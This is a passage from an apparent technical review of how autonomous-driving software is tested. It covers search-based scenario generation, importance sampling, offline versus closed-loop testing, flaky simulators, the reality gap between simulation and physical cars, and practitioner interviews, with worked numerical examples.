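1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 simulations, that chance is 95% if p = 1% but only 3% if p = 0.01%. In the second case, a search that can move toward scenarios with a shorter time to collision can help much more.

Few of these experiments show which case applies. Ben Abdessalem's team compared their method only with another genetic search. Sorokin's team tried choosing the simulator at random, but every method in their main comparison used the same search to generate scenarios. In their cut-in experiment, 40% of the simulations in the detailed simulator failed. Without random scenarios for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of that was due to the search and how much to failures being easy to find.

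Comparisons between papers are harder still, because the driving systems, simulators, budgets and definitions of failure all differ. *SimFusion*, for example, counts a near approach as a failure, while Foresee counts only collisions. The self-driving tool competitions at the workshop on search-based and fuzz testing remove these differences. The organisers give each team's road generator the same lane-keeping system, simulator and time limit, then count the valid roads that make the car leave its lane and assess how much those roads differ from one another.

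That gives a fairer ranking than a set of separate papers can. The ranking covers only a narrow task, though, because the tools generate roads without other traffic. A generator that wins by producing awkward bends may be no use for finding situations where another car cuts in dangerously.

### From finding failures to estimating how often they happen

A search deliberately chooses dangerous cut-ins, and the percentage that fail depends on how long it runs. So if 40% of its simulated cut-ins fail, that doesn't mean 40% of cut-ins on the road would.

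Importance sampling makes it possible to simulate dangerous scenarios more often and correct for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal traffic and q(x) the probability with which the tester chooses it. The estimated failure rate from n simulations is

(1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if simulation i fails and 0 if it passes. The ratio p/q is the weight. A scenario that the tester chose 500 times as often as it occurs counts for only 1/500 as much.

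Suppose 1 in 1,000 cut-ins leaves a gap of under 10 metres, half of these end in a crash, and no others do. The true crash rate is then 0.0005 per cut-in. If the tester makes half of the simulated gaps that small, each of these runs has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 simulations, about 250 crash, and the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, which matches the true rate.

To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester who drew cut-ins as they occur in traffic would need about 192,000 simulations. The weighted method needs about 290. It needs fewer because it uses knowledge of where the crashes are, which a search can provide. But q must also give every scenario in which the car might fail some chance of being drawn, and a plain search for crashes does not guarantee this.

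A poor guess about which situations are dangerous can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that ordinary gaps can also cause a crash, very rarely. Each simulation of an ordinary gap has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so one such crash in 1,000 simulations would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it five times as high. If no such crash occurred in the simulations, the estimate would be too low but look precise.

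The problem grows when other road users make many decisions during a drive, because the weight is then a product of one ratio per decision. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten of 0.5 to about 0.001, so a few runs can dominate the result. Feng and others addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously at selected moments, leaving uneventful stretches out of the training. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

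A 1,000-fold speed-up would reduce the 8.8 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation to 8.8 million. However, the speed-up is relative to driving in the same modelled traffic, and the weights correct only for the difference between that model and the tester's choices. If small gaps actually occur in three of every 1,000 cut-ins instead of one, the true crash rate in the example is 0.0015, but the method will still converge on 0.0005 however many simulations the tester runs. Recordings of ordinary driving are least informative about such rare behaviour because they contain so little of it.

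## Testing the network alone and testing the whole car in a simulator

Naziri and Stocco point out that a single simulated drive can take several minutes. A steering network could process thousands of recorded images in that time, so offline testing would save a lot of time if networks that predict well on recordings also drove well. The two main experiments on this question reached opposite conclusions, but their results are compatible.

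### How small errors add up

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) points 1° away from the direction of the lane and nothing corrects this, it drifts sideways at 20 × sin 1° = 0.35 metres per second. If its side starts 0.9 metres from the lane line, it reaches the line after about 2.6 seconds.

An error in the steering angle matters even more, because turned wheels keep changing the car's direction. After t seconds the car has moved sideways by about

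½ · (v² / L) · δ · t²

where v is the speed, L is the distance between the axles and δ is the steering error in radians. If L is 2.8 metres, an error of only 0.1° uses up the 0.9 metres in about 2.7 seconds. In an offline test, an average error of 0.1° would look excellent.

Suppose a second network steers perfectly except on one image, where it is wrong by 5°. At 20 images a second, the error turns the car by just under 2° and moves it sideways by less than 2 centimetres before the next image arrives. If the network straightens the car within half a second, the car strays by about 30 centimetres at most. But the network's average error over one second of driving is 0.25°, more than twice that of the network whose car left the lane.

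These figures assume that nothing corrects the steady error. In closed loop, the first network's input images would show the line getting closer, and the network might steer back. Whether it does depends on its training, because a human driver who keeps to the middle of the lane records few images from anywhere else. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites studies in which mean squared error was a poor guide to how a network drives, and explains that nobody can predict how small errors on single images will lead to a failure.

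### Two experiments with different answers

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues ran the same scenarios on the network alone and on the whole car in a simulator in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They extended the experiment in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), using 90 scenarios and three steering networks from the Udacity competition. They used PreScan, a commercial simulator.

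PreScan's autopilot, which has data on the exact shape of the road, first drove each scenario. For the offline test, the team ran the network on the images from that drive and compared its steering angles with the autopilot's. The network failed if its average error was 2.5° or more. For the closed-loop test, the network drove the car, and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the middle of the lane.

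| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

Almost every disagreement was a scenario that the network passed offline and failed in closed loop. In one, the network's error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane. In the two exceptions, the car stayed just inside the closed-loop limit, and the team found that it would have strayed further on a longer road.

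Passing the offline test was only weak evidence that Autumn would pass in closed loop. The network failed 84% of all the scenarios in closed loop, and 75% of those it had passed offline. Failing offline was a stronger sign, since Autumn also failed 36 of those 37 scenarios in closed loop, but this is less impressive because it failed most scenarios anyway.

The disagreement rates are not very stable. In the 2019 version, which used 50 scenarios, they were 44% for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur's rate nearly doubled in the larger experiment although the limits were the same, so the choice of scenarios must matter a lot.

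The offline limit may also have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° because they calculated that an error of this size would move a car at 30 km/h about one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. That is correct if the car is pointing 2.5° off course, but if its front wheels are 2.5° off for that long, the formula above gives nearly 4 metres. A limit of about 0.6° would then correspond to one metre. The team report that a limit of 1.25° changes the counts but not the conclusion. They could not confirm the unit of the angles in the Udacity data, so these conversions are uncertain.

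Next, they looked for conditions that would let a developer skip the closed-loop test. This took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. The best rule they found for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time, and it applied only to Chauffeur on straight roads with a particular ground surface. The most accurate rule overall predicted disagreement for Autumn on bends and was right 95% of the time.

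Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the 2019 experiment with changes and found high agreement between the two kinds of test. They objected to the original design because the autopilot and the network take different paths through a scenario, so the two tests use different images. Because the autopilot stays in its lane, its images never show the view from a car about to leave the road.

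They also objected to averaging the error over the whole drive. Suppose a network is wrong by 0.5° for most of a one-minute drive and by 10° in the last two seconds, when the car leaves the road. The average over the whole minute is 0.8°, well within the 2.5° limit, but the average over the last two seconds is 10°.

Stocco's team therefore used only the images that the network received shortly before a failure. Those images had no correct steering angle, so for each one the team found the most similar image in the training data and used its angle. They did this in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car. The offline test then missed few of the closed-loop failures and raised few false alarms, and in most cases the team could see the errors building up before the failure.

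To collect those images, however, the team first had to let the car drive until it failed. Offline tests do reveal the network's errors when they include such images, but recordings of good driving rarely contain them, so the two experiments are compatible. Developers could save the images from failed simulated drives and run each retrained network on them as a quick first check. The borrowed steering angles may be unreliable, though, if the car has reached a position unlike any in the training data.

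### What a simulator computes

A closed-loop simulation repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The simulator moves the other road users, following a script or a model of traffic.
2. It calculates what the car's sensors would detect from its current position, for example by drawing a camera image.
3. The driving system processes these readings and returns steering, throttle and brake commands.
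4. A vehicle model works out the car's new position, direction and speed.
5. The simulator checks for collisions and records the result.

For the fourth step, the simplest common choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel in the middle. If the car is at (x, y), points in direction θ and has its front wheel turned by δ, its state after a short time Δt is

x + v · cos θ · Δt

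y + v · sin θ · Δt

θ + (v / L) · tan δ · Δt

This is quick to calculate but assumes the tyres never slide. With the front wheel turned 5° at 108 km/h, the model car corners at almost three times the acceleration of gravity, while ordinary road tyres lose their grip at around one times that acceleration. A fault that appears only when the car skids would therefore never show up in the simulator.

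The length of the time step matters too, because shorter steps follow the motion more closely but take more computing time. Sorokin and colleagues used steps of 0.15 seconds in CARLA, so a car at 20 metres per second moves 3 metres in each step.

*Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing* (2023) found 181 simulators in the literature and names CARLA, AirSim and SUMO as the most popular in earlier reviews. CARLA is open source and uses the Unreal game engine to draw its towns. It treats vehicles as rigid bodies that keep their shape, while BeamNG.tech uses soft-body physics, which lets them deform. SVL, formerly LGSVL, is an open-source simulator common in older papers. LG stopped actively developing it at the start of 2022, so results obtained with it are becoming harder to reproduce and extend.

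Simpler simulators leave out much of this. CommonRoad, for example, shows traffic in two dimensions and gives the driving software the exact positions of other vehicles instead of sensor readings. It can test planning, but not whether the camera misses a pedestrian.

### When the same test gives different results

A test is flaky if repeating it without any change can give a different result. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish flakiness from the reality gap, since a simulator could give the same wrong result every time.

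A simulation can vary between runs even if the tester fixes its seed, the number from which the program generates all its random choices. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several programs or parts of a program running at once) as remaining sources of variation. If the simulator doesn't wait for the driving software, a brake command may arrive one step late on a busy computer, and with Sorokin's settings the car would travel 3 metres further before braking. Some driving systems also make random choices of their own.

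Estimates of how common flaky tests are differ widely:

- Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, studied the problem in CARLA. They found a third of the scenarios potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).
- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure.
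- Sorokin's team saw no substantial flakiness in their preliminary experiments, which included CARLA.

These figures are hard to compare, partly because a tester who repeats each test more often will find more flaky tests. If a scenario ends in a crash 5% of the time, two runs will give different results about 10% of the time, and ten runs will include both results about 40% of the time.

Flaky tests waste developers' time. Many teams run their tests automatically after every software change, and *SensoDat* (2024) notes that a flaky test can block a new version even if the driving system has no fault. The researchers who found flakiness of 1% to 5% discarded the flaky tests from their dataset. That is reasonable when the aim is a clean dataset, but it could remove some of the most useful scenarios, because a tiny variation is most likely to change the result when the car only just avoids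 a crash.

Flakiness can also mislead the search methods that generate tests. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examined this effect in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, along with whether a trained classifier could identify flaky tests with fewer repeated runs. For example, if 100 equally dangerous scenarios each have a smallest time to collision that varies by chance around 1.5 seconds, a search that runs each one once will keep the few that happened to score lowest. The new scenarios it makes from those few will be no more dangerous than if it had chosen them at random.

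### How many runs a verdict needs

As with road miles, if each run ends in a crash with probability p, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many runs a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Ul Haq's scenarios took up to 20 to 30 minutes each, so the last column assumes 20 minutes per run on one machine.

| Chance of a crash in each run | Runs needed | Time |
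|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.7 hours |
| 20% | 14 | 4.7 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 4.2 days |

After ten runs without a crash, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a crash per run is below 26%.

A majority vote is a poor way to combine the runs. If a scenario leads to a crash 20% of the time, at least two of three runs will crash only about 10% of the time, so the vote will usually pass the car. A vote makes more sense when the tester believes a simulator fault caused the odd result. Taking the median of three runs, as CoCoMagic does after a violation, also filters out odd results but can hide real failures that happen only occasionally.

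Comparing two versions of the software takes more runs than people might expect. Suppose the old version crashes in 2 of 20 runs and the retrained one in 6 of 20. If both were equally likely to crash, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 24% of the time.

All these repetitions test a single scenario. If the simulator is nearly deterministic, a tester learns more by slightly changing the other car's speed or the gap in each run, because 59 identical passes reveal little more than one. If the results vary a lot, the tester must repeat some runs exactly to tell whether a crash came from the change in the scenario or from chance.

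### When two simulators disagree

A test result may depend on the simulator, however often the test is repeated. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and others took a pedestrian-detection system that researchers had already tested by search in one simulator. They moved both the system and the search method to another simulator, Pro-SiVIC, to compare the results. Sorokin and colleagues cite this study and one by Amini's team as evidence that conclusions from a single simulator are unreliable, because some failures come from the simulator, not the driving system.

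One response is to use two simulators and look for agreement. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes an earlier method, digital siblings, which generates tests separately in each simulator and places the results on two maps like the one in *DeepHyperion*. For example, failures on roads with three turns and a tight bend are more likely to be genuine if they appear in both simulators than if they appear in only one.

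Counting a failure only when both simulators report it reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose each simulator raises a false alarm in 20% of the scenarios that are really safe, and misses 20% of the real failures. If their mistakes are independent, requiring agreement cuts false alarms to 4% of the safe scenarios but raises missed failures to 36%. The mistakes may well not be independent, for instance if both simulators assume too much grip on a wet road. In that case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and only a comparison with a physical car could expose the shared error.

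SimFusion instead uses a second simulator to save time, since its less detailed simulators are 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones. To train and assess the classifier that chooses between them, Sorokin's team ran 592 scenarios in both. They report agreement on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply that these two percentages are swapped.

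That agreement comes almost entirely from scenarios that passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of the scenarios, about ten, failed in both. The precision and recall figures imply that, of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, about 4% failed in both for one driving system and 7% for the other. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is −0.13 and 0.04 for the two systems, so the simulators agreed about as often as they would have by chance, given their failure rates.

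It is less clear which kind of disagreement was more common. The team write that the simpler simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite. This matters because a false alarm leads only to one extra run in the detailed simulator, while a tester who trusts the simpler simulator never finds out about a missed failure.

Using the less detailed simulator alone worked badly. In the pedestrian scenario, each search ran an average of 663 tests, but the detailed simulator confirmed failures in only 17 of them. In the cut-in scenario, each search ran about 610 tests, and none of the six searches found a confirmed failure. The same search in the detailed simulator found far more failures from about half as many tests.

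SimFusion needed 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulator than a search that used only that simulator. Its classifier accounts for only part of its success in finding failures. SimFusion found 17% more failures in Autoware Mini and 22% more in FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random for each scenario. A developer could therefore try mixing two simulators at random before doing the hours of paired runs needed to train a classifier.

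## Whether simulated results hold on real roads

Sorokin and colleagues compared their simulators only with each other, so their results don't show what a physical car would have done. In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways the reality gap can mislead a tester. A simulator that is easier on the car than reality gives false confidence, because the car passes tests it would fail on the road. A simulator can also raise false alarms, which are failures that would not happen to the real car.

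Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. If the simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres and passes the test. If the real road is wet and the tyres allow only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres and hits the pedestrian. A simulator might instead cause a false alarm by drawing shadows so dark that the car brakes for them.

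### Where the differences arise

Lambertenghi's team divide a test into six components, each of which can be real, simulated or a mixture. The last column gives examples.

| Component | What it covers | A difference that could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road, weather and light | The simulated road is flat and the real one slopes |
| Actors | Other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists | Simulated drivers always make room for a merging car |
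| Perception | Sensor readings | Simulated lidar picks up a dark coat through fog |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position | The simulator supplies the exact position, but satellite positioning drifts between tall buildings |
| Actuation | Steering, braking and the car's motion | The real steering responds a tenth of a second late |
| Control hardware | The onboard computer and the software on it | The onboard computer takes longer over each image than the laboratory's |

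Researchers have studied these components unevenly. Of the 235 studies, 84 address perception alone, 51 the scenario, 21 actuation and 15 the behaviour of other road users. Another 22 treat the gap as a whole, and 42 combine several aspects. None has localization as its main aspect, although seven list it as a research target, and 105 have no localization in their set-up. A driving system that relies on a precise map could steer perfectly and still cross a lane line because its position estimate is half a metre off.

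### Putting a real car into a virtual scene

The most common remedy, in 56 studies, is to replace part of the simulation with real equipment. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Valdez and Stocco (2025) built two such setups for a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop version, motion-capture cameras measure the car's position about 100 times a second. The simulator places a virtual car at the same position and generates the image its camera would show. The driving software receives this image and sends its commands to the physical car, which moves, and the cycle repeats. The test therefore combines real motion with simulated sensor readings.

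In mixed reality, the simulator draws only the added objects, such as an obstacle, and a program pastes them into the real camera image. For each pixel, the result is

α · virtual + (1 − α) · real

where α is 1 on a solid virtual object and 0 where there is none. For the depth sensor, the program keeps the smaller of the real and virtual distances. If a virtual box stands at 1.2 metres and a real chair at 0.8, the reading is 0.8, because the chair hides the box. The camera formula makes no such comparison, so in the camera image the box would cover the chair.

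To check the alignment, the team placed real and virtual obstacles in the same positions and divided the area where their outlines overlapped by the total area they covered. A perfect match scores 1. A single obstacle 120 centimetres away scored 0.90, but two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres scored only 0.29. Alignment would be harder with a full-size car, since at 20 metres per second a delay of 50 milliseconds puts a virtual pedestrian a metre out of place.

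### Better models of sensors, scenes and traffic

Sensor physics models, the subject of 28 studies, take the geometry and materials of a scene and calculate what a sensor would measure. Half of these studies model lidar. In a simple version, the strength of the signal that returns from a surface at distance r is

P(r) = K · ρ · e^(−2αr) / r²

K depends on the sensor, ρ is the share of the light that the surface reflects, and α describes how much light the fog removes per metre. The factor of 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. If a lidar can just detect a dark coat at 100 metres in clear air, its range for the same coat falls to about 43 metres in fog with α = 0.02. A car at 90 km/h that reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 77 metres to stop. In a simulator without the fog term, the car would therefore pass the test even though it cannot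 stop in time in the fog.

Researchers validate such models by comparing simulated readings with real measurements. Three of the 235 studies used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray. Others ran the same object detector on real and simulated readings and compared how often it found the objects. Equal scores are encouraging, but a detector could find 80% of the objects in both sets and miss different objects in each.

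Image translation makes a simulated image look more like a photograph. One well-known method, CycleGAN, doesn't need matching pairs of simulated and real pictures. It trains one network to turn simulated images into realistic ones and another to turn them back, and penalises both networks if an image comes back changed. This makes the road more likely to stay in the same place in the translated image, but doesn't guarantee it. Diffusion models can do a similar job, guided by a simulated image or a description.

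Lambertenghi, Valdez and Stocco warn that generative methods can introduce false details, slow down the simulation and leave errors in the car's motion uncorrected. A common check compares the statistics of a whole collection of generated images with those of real ones, so a translator that occasionally erased a stop line could still do well.

Neural rendering takes camera images from a recorded drive, along with the camera's position for each, and builds a three-dimensional scene that can be drawn from new positions. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives the colour and density at any point in the scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of semi-transparent blobs instead, which is usually faster to draw. Both calculate the colour of a pixel by adding up what lies along the line of sight:

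C = Σᵢ cᵢ · aᵢ · (1 − a₁) · … · (1 − aᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th point or blob and aᵢ is its opacity. If the line passes through a bright haze (brightness 0.9, opacity 0.2) and ends at a dark wall (brightness 0.3, opacity 1), the pixel's brightness is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42.

Researchers can test a reconstruction by leaving out some of the recorded images and checking whether the program redraws them correctly. But those images come from the original route. In a closed-loop test, the car may swerve to a position where nobody took a picture, and according to the mapping study, a match with the recording does not establish accuracy there.

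Recorded traffic causes a similar problem. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, a replayed vehicle behind it will drive into it, causing a false alarm. Traffic models, the subject of 29 studies, let the other vehicles react. The developer feeds in recorded speeds and distances, adjusts the model until its traffic resembles the recordings, and then compares the two on data not used in the adjustment.

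Comparing averages is a weak way to check whether simulated traffic matches real traffic. If every simulated driver leaves a two-second gap, the average gap is the same as on a real road where one driver in ten leaves half a second and the rest leave about 2.2 seconds. But the simulation has no tailgaters, the drivers a tester most needs to include.

### How studies check their remedies

Of the 103 studies that only tried to reduce the gap, 45 compared their results directly with matching real data or drives, and 15 had no substantive evaluation. Lambertenghi and colleagues also recorded what each of the 235 studies used as its reference. In 55 studies, the scene, the sensing and the control of the car were all real, and 50 of these involved physical experiments. In another 49, the scene and sensing were real but the reference had no control component, so it could be used to judge a sensor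 model but not closed-loop driving. Fourteen studies used an entirely simulated reference.

The review groups most of the studies' measurements into four families: sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. Eight studies reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. A disengagement is a moment when the automated system gives up or loses control of the driving. Eighty-nine studies tested no driving function, so they had no pass/fail result to compare.

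### The same test in simulation and on a physical car

*Mind the Gap!* compared test verdicts from a 1:16-scale car with those from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its track. The researchers matched the virtual camera to the real one and calibrated the steering so that each command turned both cars' wheels to the same angle. Three steering networks then followed the lane in both settings, including in 642 tests with degraded or adversarial images.

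The simulated and physical cars produced statistically indistinguishable steering angles but took noticeably different paths, which is possible because two cars can use the same mix of angles at different points on the track. Degraded images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in simulation, so the simulated results gave false confidence. Adversarial images were more effective in simulation, where many of the failures were false alarms.

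The physical car had no instrument to measure its distance from the middle of the lane. The team estimated this distance with a neural network trained on simulated images that CycleGAN had made more realistic. They compared the estimates with human labels, but some of the measured difference in paths may still come from errors in these estimates.

The twin was more useful for choosing physical tests. The team ran each steering network repeatedly on the same image, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and used the variation in its outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They report that selecting tests by this uncertainty in simulation could halve the number of physical runs.

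The 2025 experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers more kinds of test. It used the same type of small car with two driving systems, an end-to-end network trained on almost 180,000 real camera images, including mirrored copies, and a modular system that detected obstacles with the depth sensor. On the easy track the obstacles stood on straights, and on the hard track one stood in a bend and another just after it. The team also used a second room that did not appear in the training images. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

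| System and track | Physical car | Simulator | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

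With the end-to-end network, the same simulator raised false alarms on the hard track and missed failures in the new room. The team attributes these errors to simulated images that differed from the real ones the network had trained on and lacked whatever confused it in the new room. A developer therefore could not assume that either the simulator's passes or its failures were always right.

The team traced the modular system's failures in the physical runs to perception, which was too easy in the simulator. When they gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles instead of the depth sensor's detections, all eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded.

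Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as physical tests in all six rows, but the samples are tiny. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%. The results also come from a toy-sized car at low speed, and the mapping study found only one paper on whether small vehicles are a valid substitute for full-size ones.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, paused and went on. The team varied when the pedestrian started, how far it walked before pausing and how long it paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

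Researchers ran 1,294 simulations in a virtual copy of a Californian test site, and about 2% were unsafe. They then repeated seven of the simulated tests on the real track, for a total of 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Narrowly safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was useful for choosing track tests. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and the team could do only about 25 runs in the other half. If 2% of tests are unsafe, picking 25 at random would probably have found no unsafe runs. One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended with the car hitting the dummy.

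The table is weaker evidence that a pass in simulation means the car is safe. Five clean runs are compatible with a 45% chance that any given run is unsafe. Simulated passes are also far more common than simulated failures. If 62.5% of the 2% of tests that fail in simulation are unsafe on the track, they make up 1.25% of all tests. If about 1.3% of the passing tests were also unsafe in reality, there would be just as many of them, and the simulator would miss half the dangerous cases even though nearly 99% of its passes were correct.

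Individual runs differed a lot from their simulations. In one narrowly safe test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. In another, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. This was partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The team therefore repeated four of the track runs in simulation with the recorded timings. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones several times as much as they differed from each other. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not properly represent a slight slope.

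These results are for driving software from January 2019. Of the 235 studies, 76 used a full-size vehicle, but most of those were not about whether a simulated pass or failure holds on the road.

### Why realistic images can still give wrong verdicts

In the 2025 experiment, mixed-reality images with obstacles scored 0.93 for similarity to real ones, on a common scale where 1 is a perfect match, while purely simulated images scored 0.21. The verdicts improved too. This shows that perception mattered for these two systems, but not that better-looking simulated images would have had the same effect, because most of each mixed image was the real camera picture.

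Image scores also give little weight to small objects. In a picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a pedestrian 50 metres away might cover 340 pixels, or 0.016% of the image. If a translator erased the pedestrian and changed each of those pixels by 100 brightness levels, the mean squared error over the whole image would be about 1.6. Brightening the entire picture by two levels would give an error of 4, so the picture without the pedestrian would score as more accurate.

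Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that images that look alike to a person can produce different activity inside a network. Failures may also come from parts of the software other than perception. Fremont and colleagues attributed only one of their six unsafe track runs, the one that ended in the collision, to a perception failure. They attributed four to planning, in which Apollo kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and going ahead, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

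Correcting one error in a simulator can make its results less accurate if that error was cancelling out another. Suppose a real car travelling at 20 metres per second detects a pedestrian 40 metres away, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops after 35 metres and passes the test. The simulated car detects the pedestrian too early, at 45 metres, but brakes at only 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 43 metres to stop, so it also passes. If a developer then improves the simulated images so that the car detects the pedestrian at 40 metres, as the real one does, it still needs 43 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian.

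For this reason, Lambertenghi's team call for public collections of tests run both in simulation and physically, with counts of both kinds of disagreement. At present, few researchers could build on each other's comparisons, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

Paired tests can also make an inaccurate simulator useful. The mapping study cites Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique called control variates. In its basic form, the estimate of the real average is

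r̄ + b · (S̄ − s̄)

where r̄ is the average over the physical runs, s̄ is the simulated average for the same scenarios, S̄ is the simulated average over a much larger set, and b is how much the real result typically changes when the simulated one changes by 1. Suppose the real car stays an average of 6.0 metres from pedestrians in 20 paired tests, and the simulated car 5.0. If the simulated average over 10,000 tests is 4.5 and b is 0.8, the estimate is 6.0 + 0.8 × (4.5 − 5.0) = 5.6 metres. It makes no difference that the simulator was a metre too low on average in the paired tests.

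The benefit depends on the correlation between simulated and real results. With a correlation of 0.8, a tester needs only about 36% as many physical runs for the same precision, but with 0.2 the tester still needs 96%. The paired scenarios must also be a random sample from the larger set, not hand-picked like those on the Californian track. If the developer retrains the network, both b and the correlation may change, and the tester needs new physical runs to find out.

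## What companies do and what they find missing in the research

After thousands of simulations and some matching physical runs, a company still has to decide whether a version is ready for the road. Companies publish little about how they do this, so researchers ask the people who do the testing. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song and colleagues interviewed nine testers at nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. Six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees, and one had ten or fewer.

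Seven of the nine interviewees were existing contacts of the research team, none worked in the United States, and nobody checked their accounts against company records. So the interviews can show what some companies do, but not how common those practices are.

### Planning tests and deciding when to stop

The interviewees begin with the function being tested, since parking and motorway driving need different scenarios and pass criteria. They then choose a test environment that can supply the evidence they need. Software simulation may be enough to check whether the car picks a sensible gap in traffic, but it cannot reveal a slow connection between a sensor and the onboard computer. Nearly all of them combine simulation with hardware and vehicle tests. They did not describe a fixed sequence of tests, and they go back to earlier stages as the software changes.

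The interviewees use several criteria to decide when to stop testing. One engineering manager compares the results with requirements set before the tests began. Two interviewees look at performance and coverage, two rely partly on experience when the stopping point is unclear, and two say that time and resources also limit how much they test.

Two companies also wait for what the paper calls data saturation, the point at which they have enough driving data and the car's behaviour stays consistent as mileage increases. One releases software in stages, each with a mileage target. The other said it was hard to know how many miles are enough.

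In an earlier study, *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2022), an interviewee said that 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres of road testing were needed, covering motorways, country roads and cities. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 100,000 kilometres without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car crashes less often than about once every 21,000 miles. Their benchmark for human drivers was about one reported crash every 530,000 miles. Driving 100,000 kilometres can therefore turn up surprises, but it cannot show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

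One of the nine interviewees uses a safety case to organise the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A diagram splits the main claim into smaller claims and links each to its evidence. This helps people find gaps in the argument, but the interviewee said it does not settle what counts as "safe enough" in the main claim.

Song and colleagues list 13 challenges, and the interviewees had at least partial answers to many of them, such as adding recorded traffic to their scenario collections. They had no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria, argue that a learned system is safe, or reproduce critical failures that occur only occasionally. Tracing such a failure can involve the test team, the owners of the system and several suppliers.

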